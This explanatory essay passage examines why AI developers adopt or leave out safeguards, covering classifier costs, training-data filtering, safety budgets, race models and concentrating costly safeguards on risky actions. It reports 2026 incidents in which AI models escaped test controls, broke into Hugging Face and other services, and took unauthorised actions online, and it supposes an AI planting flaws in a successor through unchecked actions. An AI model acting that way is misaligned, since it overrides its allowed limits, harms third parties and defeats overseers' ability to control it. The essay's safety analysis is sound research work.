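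Anthropic adopted these safeguards before later research made them cheaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company first released models with them in May 2025. The published compute overhead was still 23.7% at that time. If research changed the company's decision, it was probably the earlier work that reduced refusals from the prototype's level. The later work made an existing safeguard cheaper and may have widened its use, since Cunningham and colleagues write that the old costs "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They add that OpenAI has a two-stage system of its own, in which a low-compute filter picks out sensitive topics for closer checking. Two leading developers therefore accept the expense of this kind of safeguard.

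### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues filtered training documents with little compute. They used a list of keywords to clear more than 90% of the documents and a small classifier to check the rest. The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. Models trained on the filtered data resisted retraining on the removed topic for more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences, but they could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

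Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing on the hazardous questions and the filtered one scored 5.8 points above, so the filter removed a third of the knowledge the test could detect.

Some developers filter their training data. Filtering has been "the safeguard of choice" in AI models of biology, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. This made ESM3-open much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but only slightly worse on other proteins. OpenAI also reported filtering out hazardous biological knowledge when it trained the open-weight model (one that anyone can download) that it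 released in 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

It is hard to judge how much protection these filters give. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of O'Brien and colleagues' paper, notes that none of the providers who report filtering explain their methods, how much they remove or how filtering affects the model. Stella Biderman, one of the paper's authors, told Fortune that companies with the money to do this work keep their training secret, partly because of competition and worries about copyright.

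Anthropic decided not to rely on filtering training data to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most relevant text had little effect, and the company expected that removing enough to make a difference would also remove much of the biology and chemistry that makes its models useful to scientists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists high costs, filtering mistakes and damage to data quality as obstacles to filtering for large models.

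Better filters might change this. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which reduces unwanted abilities just as much and does less damage to other abilities. Anthropic has developed a method called GRAM that separates knowledge with both good and harmful uses from the model's other knowledge. It hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model, and it warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Research could still matter a great deal for filtering, even though a basic filter costs almost nothing.

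### Training that weakens a product and training that improves it

Xie and colleagues suspected that safety training hurts reasoning because the examples usually come from a different model and don't match the way the trained model writes. They had the model rewrite each example in its own words, then trained it on the results. With short refusals, this recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 points of accuracy lost to ordinary safety training.

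How much rewording helped depended on the examples. With STAR-1, one of the other datasets, the model lost only 17 points to begin with, and rewording recovered just 3.4 of them. With a third dataset, R1-ACT, the model gave safe answers 98.4% of the time on three tests but harmful ones about 40% of the time on a fourth, with or without rewording. A developer that looked only at the first three tests would think the model was much safer than it was.

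These are academic experiments on fairly small models, so they don't show that commercial developers face such large losses or have adopted the remedy. Huang and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek described the final training of its R1 model as improving both harmlessness and reasoning. They also cite researchers who reported that all their automated attacks on R1 succeeded. DeepSeek may have avoided a large loss of reasoning ability partly because its safety training had so little effect.

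InstructGPT is a clearer example of alignment training that was commercially worth its cost. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike reports that people comparing answers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Most of OpenAI's customers also preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. The original models were hard to use because nobody had trained them to help. Other developers used the same kind of training for their own assistants, as one would expect if it made products better.

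The comparison left out refusals and other content restrictions, which may have their own drawbacks. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with more cautious restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The competitors were used more widely, though he points out that they differed in other ways too. Companies have an obvious reason to train a model to follow instructions, since users notice the difference, but less reason to train it to refuse. InstructGPT also required research before OpenAI could adopt it, so it doesn't show that safety gets built in without effort.

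### Cheap safeguards that companies didn't use

Anthropic had classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons but failed to use them on its contractors' conversations. The Next Web reports that this lasted from May 2025 until April 2026 and involved 133 million chats. According to a blog post on the company's disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier. It went back and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, although the new rating was still "low". Running the classifiers on these chats would have taken some compute, but nobody seems to have decided against it for that reason, so reducing the compute they needed would not have helped.

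In another example, from July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running under reduced safeguards. Evaluators can have a good reason to reduce safeguards, because they learn little about how dangerous a model could be if it refuses to attack anything. But the test's safety then depends on the protections around the model.

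Those protections had already shown signs of failing. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it missed or failed to act on several warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a team noticed in late May that models were getting out of their test environment. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* adds that the teams who saw the problem in May "failed to raise alarms". OpenAI later concluded that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

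The important warning is easier to pick out afterward. A company that stopped work after every alert would lose a lot of time, and the reports don't include the number of false alarms OpenAI's staff were dealing with. But passing on a warning takes very little effort, and OpenAI already had the information.

Anthropic found similar problems in its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents to a mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment. As at OpenAI, the models were deliberately running without some of their safeguards. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The letter is highly critical, but it takes these dates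 from Anthropic's reply to earlier questions. Anthropic could have reviewed the records sooner without inventing a new technique.

Both companies then promised fairly ordinary improvements. OpenAI said it would isolate its test environments, restrict their internet access and put more compute into monitoring, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned new rules for outside testers. As the reassignment of engineers shows, basic precautions can be expensive even when each one sounds simple. A company might ignore a long list of small safeguards because it doesn't want to pay for them all.

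A smaller dispute shows that developers may skip a safeguard because they prefer another one. Test designers often add a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, to documents containing test questions so that developers can find those documents and keep them out of training data. A model that has already seen the questions may get a misleadingly good score. Searching for the string takes very little effort, but *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both reproduce one, which suggests that it was in their training data. Google had chosen another method. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini said that this method works better because it catches the questions whether or not the string is there, but that they would still have used both. The post doesn't explain why Claude could reproduce the string.

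### Ten people with a small budget

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagined a company that doesn't take the risk of misaligned AI seriously but has ten staff members who do. They can work on safety as long as it is easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. He sometimes pictured them having 3% of the company's compute. The company would also remove any safeguard that disrupted other people's work. Shlegeris thought the team could still reduce the risk substantially with cheap safeguards, and that outsiders should start developing techniques for it to use.

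Shah objected that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make somebody else's work harder. He thought that people outside AI companies underestimate how complicated the companies' systems are and how many constraints their staff work under. He made an exception for monitoring a company's own use of AI after the fact. That would still get in some people's way, but probably not much, and the company might welcome it if it could learn something else it wanted to know from the same analysis.

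Shah also thought that 3% was too much compute. Ten people would be 1% of the staff in a company with 1,000 researchers, so he would start with 1%. He would then go down to about 0.3%, because a safety team isn't one of the groups that need the most compute, and the company would value its work less than other research. Another participant, who had persuaded Shlegeris to use the higher figure, argued that some requests would be so obviously reasonable that the team could get more than its share. A third participant replied that 3% would probably be more than OpenAI had promised its former superalignment team and then failed to provide.

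The two estimates differ by a factor of ten, but Shah thought a team could do useful work with 0.3% and that the bigger problem would be getting colleagues to cooperate. One person suggested in reply that he was relying too much on his experience at Google, where the systems are unusually complicated, and that the ten people would mostly deal with AI used inside the company. Nobody in the discussion had data on how often such teams succeed. The events at OpenAI fit Shah's view fairly well, since people noticed the problem and the tests continued anyway.

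Shlegeris has since become less enthusiastic about this approach. In the Redwood Research post on safety and usefulness, he still expects a few people using cheap techniques to provide important protection, but he now puts more emphasis on getting companies to make bigger sacrifices.

### Why companies leave cheap safeguards out

A safeguard can use almost no compute and still require several teams to change how they work. Suppose it needs five teams, and each has a 90% chance of doing its part, independently of the others. The chance that all five cooperate is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, compared with a 100% chance of adoption for a safeguard with no cost in the earlier model of a softer limit. Saving more compute wouldn't close this gap, but a redesign that involved only one team would raise the chance to 90%. For this reason, Shlegeris favours techniques that let one team deal with most of the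 complexity. Anthropic writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that many of its safety goals will need people in different departments to coordinate across reporting lines.

Sometimes the people who could fix a problem never hear about it. One participant in the discussion of *Ten people on the inside* worried that a company might stop information from passing between its teams. Shah replied that he thought information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people, and stays fairly bad even when the organisation works to improve it. If he is right, a company can have an affordable safeguard and want to use it, yet fail to switch it on in one part of its business.

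Outside pressure can get a company to act, but it can also produce what Shlegeris, in the Redwood Research post, calls "safety theater". Outside risk assessors concentrate on what they can justify to their audience. Legislators have to choose measures in advance and write checkable rules, while companies lobby to change them.

A legal limit on total risk would avoid much of this, because each company could look for the cheapest way to meet it. Shlegeris doubts that governments will pass one. He expects AI companies to create roughly a 10% or 20% chance of an AI takeover each year, and he thinks any regulator who believed those figures would take far more drastic action. If a company reported meeting a legal limit, he would suspect its risk assessment was wrong.

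The 2026 incidents suggest how outside pressure can fail to get a cheap safeguard adopted. Reporters and politicians can easily understand an announcement that 150 engineers are moving to security, but they can't easily see whether a classifier covers every group of users. They had no reason to ask about contractors' chats before Anthropic disclosed the gap. Researchers can help by developing safeguards that outsiders can test. Shlegeris gives this as one reason for his interest in AI control, which aims to keep a model from causing harm even if it tries to.

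### Is the answer research or implementation?

A company that already has a working safeguard mainly needs someone to put it into use and check that it keeps running. Anthropic could have compared a list of its users with a list of its classifiers. OpenAI could have decided in advance who had to respond to a warning and who could stop a test. OpenAI is now building automated alerts that should reach staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident. Outside researchers can't do most of this work for a company, but they can design safeguards that need less of it.

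Some failures did involve gaps in knowledge. Anthropic says its checks before release "did not warn us" how badly its models could behave. It has added tests aimed at this behaviour, but expects monitoring to become harder as models advance and calls the problem "unsettled science". O'Brien worries that companies treat data filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models, when attackers can retrain the model on the filtered-out material or supply it in a prompt. He thinks progress depends more on new science than on expanding known techniques. In both cases, research could make the protection more effective, which matters more than making it cheaper.

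Companies are therefore less likely to adopt cheap safeguards than the first premise implies, but much of the advice that people draw from it still holds. If a company isn't using a cheap safeguard because nobody is responsible for it, a researcher who makes it even cheaper will achieve little. The risk remains unless someone makes sure the safeguard is used. That work may be worth more than another research paper, and it may be missing even at companies that take safety seriously. One participant in the discussion of *Ten people on the inside* thought that an extra person to implement safeguards would make much less difference at Anthropic, because many people there would already try to do it. More than a year later, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had been off for eleven months.

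## How much cost will developers accept, and what changes it?

The second premise, that developers won't adopt safeguards that cost more than their safety budgets, is true almost by definition, because a safety budget is the most cost a developer will accept. But the argument also depends on budgets being fairly stable. Otherwise a cost that is prohibitive when researchers start work may be acceptable by the time they finish. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both changed how much they would give up for safety, and Anthropic both raised and lowered its limit within six months.

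### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The commitment applied whether or not competitors did the same. Taken literally, it set no limit on how much delay Anthropic would accept.

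The company withdrew that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so competition had never tested the old commitment.

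Cost was part of the reasoning. Anthropic (2026) reports that ASL-3, its current level of protection, had come at "reasonable costs" to the company. ASL-3 includes the classifiers that block help with weapons. Anthropic doubted that it could manage the higher levels alone, citing a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting a model's files from the most capable state attackers. RAND judged that standard "currently not possible" and expected that meeting it would take help from national security agencies, so a larger company budget would not be enough.

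Anthropic also found it hard to tell when a model had become dangerous enough to justify the expense. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the results came in. Without clearer evidence, the company had a weak case for asking competitors or governments to share the cost.

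The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. Because this promise is about robustness rather than spending, later savings on classifiers made it cheaper to fulfill.

For models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, Anthropic's willingness to delay depends on its rivals. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic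 will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

In effect, this ties the time a company will spend on safety to its lead over competitors. A company with a four-month lead can spend up to about four months on safety, while one level with a careless rival has promised no delay. The condition about copying a competitor also gives research that makes safeguards less burdensome a second way to influence developers. If OpenAI finds an effective safeguard that adds little expense or delay, Anthropic has said it will try to match it.

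In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 keeps this sentence and describes the April revision as mostly a clarification. But a promise to consider pausing is much weaker than a commitment to pause, which is how Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy. The written policy therefore committed Anthropic to less delay than before.

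### What the companies gave up in 2026

By the end of August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both interrupted some of their most advanced work. Fortune (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July also broke into four other services. OpenAI explains what it stopped afterwards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The details of Anthropic's interruption come from its post of 31 August and from reports on it by OODA Loop and Gizmodo. Much of the work they stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards successful attempts.

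| Company | What it gave up | How long | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The usual work of about 150 product engineers, who moved to security, reliability and privacy | From early April | Concern about security |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The break-in and early tests of Astra, an unreleased model |
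| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks | Tests of Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Compute for monitoring, about 20% of the inference compute it monitors | Continuing | The break-in and the tests of Astra |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | No end date announced by 31 August | Its own three incidents |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August | Its own three incidents |

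OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during the August pauses. It had imposed a broader restriction straight after the break-in, when it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each project separately. On 18 August a significant number of projects were still waiting. The company moved safety and alignment projects to the new system first, because pausing research also delays safety work.

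OpenAI writes that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no dollar figure. Anthropic told Axios that it used its pauses to set up real-time monitoring and better isolate its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Its product teams also stopped developing new features, and researchers who normally work on the first stage of training were assigned to safeguards and security instead.

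Anthropic accepted some of these costs before it knew of any incident. According to Gizmodo, the engineers' move began in early April, more than three months before the company began reviewing its records after OpenAI's disclosure. Around the time the move began, Anthropic also said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Withholding a finished model can cost far more than a few weeks of delay.

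Astra is harder to classify. The model had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI slowed it because it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. But OpenAI announced this on 7 August, less than three weeks after disclosing the break-in, and might have decided differently if the break-in had not been so recent.

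The rest followed accidents. Nolan (2026) links Anthropic's training pause to incidents including one during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic says the Institute, which reported the incident on 4 August, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. These cases don't show that the companies would have paused if the same weaknesses had been found without a model exploiting them.

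OpenAI's monitoring is the best example of a developer coming to accept more overhead. The company already monitored its internal use of frontier models and its most advanced training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. In August it began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended the rule to all use of the model with tools. The overhead of about 20% is close to the 23.7% that Anthropic's first classifiers added to the compute for answering users. Better technique may have helped, because the new system uses simple detectors to choose what to examine more closely. Still, OpenAI chose to monitor far more of its work within weeks of the break-in, which suggests that its willingness to accept overhead changed more than the overhead itself.

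### Why competition shrinks the budget

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate a simple model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Several teams race to build a transformative AI system. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is

*c* − *s*.

The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but finds losing to a safe winner as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

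Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ, and every team knows the others' capabilities. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses *s*, the runner-up gets slightly less than *s* − Δ by overtaking and (1 − *e*)*s* by accepting defeat. It accepts defeat if

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4, because the runner-up would rather lose than take the extra risk. At maximum enmity, the safety level equals the lead, which is close to the rule Anthropic wrote for itself a decade later.

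Adding teams makes this worse. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1). When μ is no greater than *e*, the average chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

With μ at 0.5 and maximum enmity, this gives a risk of 83% with two teams and 92% with five. The model measures capability relative to the cost of full safety, so halving that cost doubles μ and still lowers the risk with two teams to 67%. The leader gives up its whole lead in either case, but it gets more safety when the cost is lower.

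Another way to get developers to accept more safety is to make losing less painful. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which the winner gives away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away half, and every team values the donations as highly as its own profits, enmity falls by half and the leader can maintain twice as much safety. It is optimistic to assume that companies value donations this highly.

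Teams in this model choose once, so they cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone) and lasting joint restraint is not. If the risk is high, the firms can sustain restraint, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risk levels, both outcomes are possible.

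Suppose two equally advanced firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and by 5% if both slow to the pace of safety knowledge, which advances half as fast. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms do better at the slower pace when that risk is more than 5% a year. Each may still be tempted to break away, especially if it can hide its progress for a while and so build a larger lead before its rival responds. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

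*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion. It assumes that the race is already under way and that almost all of the prize goes to the first to deploy. If a rival's failure would ruin a firm as surely as its own, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the firm's decision whether to wait. What matters is whether the firm's own restraint makes the world safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can, because a leader that pauses lets safety knowledge catch up, but restraint doesn't help if a rival is about to deploy anyway.

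The preemption paper also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not deter the race. The July incidents did lead to pauses, so warnings can affect a safety budget. But OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and a delay of a few weeks doesn't refute a prediction about the whole race.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a simplified version of such a race. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, after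 which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The data didn't support the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest was that players imitated their opponents. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one.

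The result in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player fell behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first choices. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly negative. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices than that falling behind leads them to take risks.

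### Rules that bind every rival

If competition limits how much developers will give up for safeguards, a rule that applies to all competitors should raise that limit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of this increase in a model with three developers. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the risk before each developer would accept it. Risk is measured as accumulated hazard, where 1% is about one percentage point of risk as long as the total is small.

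Under a common rule all three slow down together, so none loses its place. The only cost of a month's delay is that the rewards come later, which Gan puts at 0.25%. A developer racing against the others needs much more:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% = about 8.3%.

In the model, a racing developer demands 33 times as much safety for the same delay as it would under a common rule. The safety it demands has two parts. The first is three times as large as under the common rule because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The second, 7.5%, comes from the better odds of winning the commercial prize by arriving a month sooner. Three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms every human scientist, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

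These figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the competition so that racing developers spend half their compute on research. The model therefore can't show that competition causes that speed. With a starting risk of 25%, the racing developer demands about seven times as much safety for a month's delay, rather than 33 times. The common rule almost halts research, cutting it to 0.06% of compute, and ignores income from customers. If the rule can delay the result by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

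Gan's model is also relevant to Anthropic's case against pausing alone. If one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow down only a little, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is a large reduction, though it is 27% of what the common rule achieves. Anthropic worries that a lone pause could make the world less safe, partly because the company would lose influence over how others handle safety. The model leaves out that influence, so the disagreement depends on how much difference a careful company makes by staying at the front.

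Existing laws require much less than Gan's common rule. Anthropic names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act as early examples of governments requiring developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. A company can publish such a plan without accepting any particular delay or expense. Its rivals must publish too, so complying puts it at little competitive disadvantage. Publication may also help rivals trust each other, since hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

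A law requiring specific safeguards would give even a company that cares nothing about safety a reason to adopt them. If, hypothetically, leaving out a safeguard carried a 40% chance of a $50 million fine, the company should be willing to pay up to $20 million for the safeguard just to avoid the fine. If competitors must also pay for it, the company has less reason to fear losing customers to them.

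Voluntary agreements lack this force. On 29 September 2026, six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each developer still gains as much as before by going faster. Companies that agreed on a speed limit among themselves might violate competition law. This may be why Anthropic, in the statement quoted by Axios, called for a "lawful", verifiable and effective way to pace development. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who object that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

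### How far the budget moves

The cost a company has accepted is only a lower limit on what it would accept. By that measure, both companies would pay for roughly a fifth more compute on the work they wanted to protect, and both would delay some important training for at least a few weeks. Upper limits are harder to find. The clearest is Anthropic's refusal to promise an open-ended pause while careless rivals continue, though it kept the option of pausing.

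Changes of this size can matter as much as a research breakthrough. Suppose a safeguard takes two weeks and the developer's budget for delay is one week. In the earlier model with a soft limit, the chance of adoption is 20%. If an accident raises the budget to four weeks, the chance rises to 80%. With the budget still at one week, researchers would have to cut the delay from two weeks to half a week to reach the same 80%.

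The direction of such changes is easier to predict than their timing or size. Accidents, a comfortable lead and rules that bind competitors should all raise the cost developers will accept, while a close race should lower it. But nobody can predict when an accident will happen, and in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same risks and profits can lead to either a race or restraint, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Written policies are also an uncertain guide. Someone who read Anthropic's February policy would probably not have expected the company to interrupt its own training that summer.

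A developer's safety budget can also shrink again once concern fades. A pause is temporary, but monitoring takes compute every day, so OpenAI will have to keep deciding whether monitoring is worth about a fifth of the compute it covers.

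## Is research on very expensive safeguards wasted?

A safeguard that makes a model a hundred times as expensive to run, or takes five years to build, is far beyond anything OpenAI or Anthropic accepted in 2026.

The case against working on a very expensive safeguard is that it prevents no harm unless somebody uses it before the dangerous system arrives. In the earlier model with a soft limit, halving the cost from 100 to 50 times the budget raises the chance of adoption by 0.03 percentage points, about a thousandth of the gain from halving it at the best starting point. Even a 90% cut would leave the cost at ten times the budget, with a 1% chance of adoption.

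Researchers may also run out of time. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project believes that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current trajectory doesn't leave enough. If he is right, researchers who spend years on a distant solution could have spent them on safeguards a company would use.

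This calculation assumes that the developer applies the safeguard to all its work and that its budget stays the same. But the developer could use the safeguard for only a small part of its work, use it where no customer can switch to a rival, or keep it available until the budget grows.

### Paying only where the danger is

Ozzie Gooen's *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, from June 2026, is the source of the earlier example in which a hundredfold cost on 0.1% of actions adds about 10% overall. The extra cost rises in proportion to the share of actions that get the safeguard:

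| Share of actions | Extra cost at 10 times the price | Extra cost at 100 times the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% | 990% |
| All | 900% | 9,900% |

Using the hundredfold safeguard on 1% of actions doubles the developer's costs, and using it on 10% multiplies them by almost eleven. A developer that will accept a 20% increase can use it on about one action in 500.

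These figures assume that all actions cost the same without safeguards. Dangerous actions may well be longer than average, since designing a new model takes more work than answering a question about cooking. If they use ten times as much compute as ordinary actions, 0.1% of actions account for about 1% of the compute, and safeguards raise the total cost by 98% instead of 9.9%.

Success then depends on finding the dangerous actions beforehand. Suppose a developer's model takes a million actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A screening system catches 900 of those but also mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless actions, or 9,990. The developer pays the hundredfold price on all 10,890 flagged actions, which raises its costs by 108%, and more than nine-tenths of that increase comes from harmless actions. To keep the increase to 20%, the system could flag only about one harmless action in 900, and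 it would still miss 100 dangerous ones.

Existing screens are much less selective than this. The first stage of Anthropic's current classifiers passes about 5.5% of conversations to a fuller check, which is affordable because that check is cheap. If the fuller check made a conversation cost a hundred times as much, checking the same share would add about 540% to the total cost of running conversations. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company with a cheap second check has no reason to make its first one more selective.

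Gooen suggests two ways to make the dangerous share small. One is to get better at judging which tasks are critical. He thinks some cases are obvious, such as developing and deploying frontier models. He also thinks that if a company sold more reliable agents at a hundred times the price, customers would use them for some of their most important work. A commenter asked what the "top n% of tasks" was meant to rank, since companies already run classifiers on every prompt. Gooen replied that those classifiers mainly block requests that are hazardous in themselves, whereas he meant tasks where a mistake would do great damage, such as work on a database for a nuclear weapons programme.

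Recent accidents partly support both sides. The July break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, the kind of work a developer could mark as dangerous in advance. But Anthropic overlooked its contractors' conversations for eleven months, and a list of critical tasks would have had the same gap if its writers had forgotten about contractors.

Gooen's other suggestion depends less on prediction. Companies give a few trusted people access to the bank account and make everyone else ask, rather than trying to guess which employee will steal. A developer could similarly arrange its systems so that only an expensive, carefully vetted agent can change security settings or release a model. By designing its systems this way, the developer would control what share of actions is expensive.

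This works best when harm requires access to something, and less well when the harm could be hidden in ordinary work. An AI system that helps design its successor might plant a flaw through many small choices about training data, none of which needs special permission. A system trying to cause harm would also have a reason to do it through actions the developer doesn't check. Gooen concedes that risk may be spread too widely for anyone to concentrate protection, although he doesn't expect this. His own example of an obvious case, frontier development, could cover much of what an AI company uses its models for.

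He also mentions using the expensive agents to give feedback while training ordinary ones. The developer would then pay the high price for each piece of feedback instead of each time a customer used the product, though the ordinary agents might not learn everything that made the expensive ones safe.

### Work that faces no market

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike accepts a far higher performance tax on AI systems that do alignment research because these systems don't have to win customers. A very safe but inefficient system might be useless as a product and still do good research.

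Suppose alignment research for a new model would normally take 1% as much compute as developing the model. If the safe system needs 1,000% more compute to do the same research, the cost becomes

1% × (1 + 10) = 11%

of the original development cost. The project as a whole becomes about 10% more expensive. Leike concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on how much work there is to do. The hundredfold case needs a smaller starting share. At 1%, the research would cost as much as developing the model, whereas at 0.1% it would cost a tenth as much.

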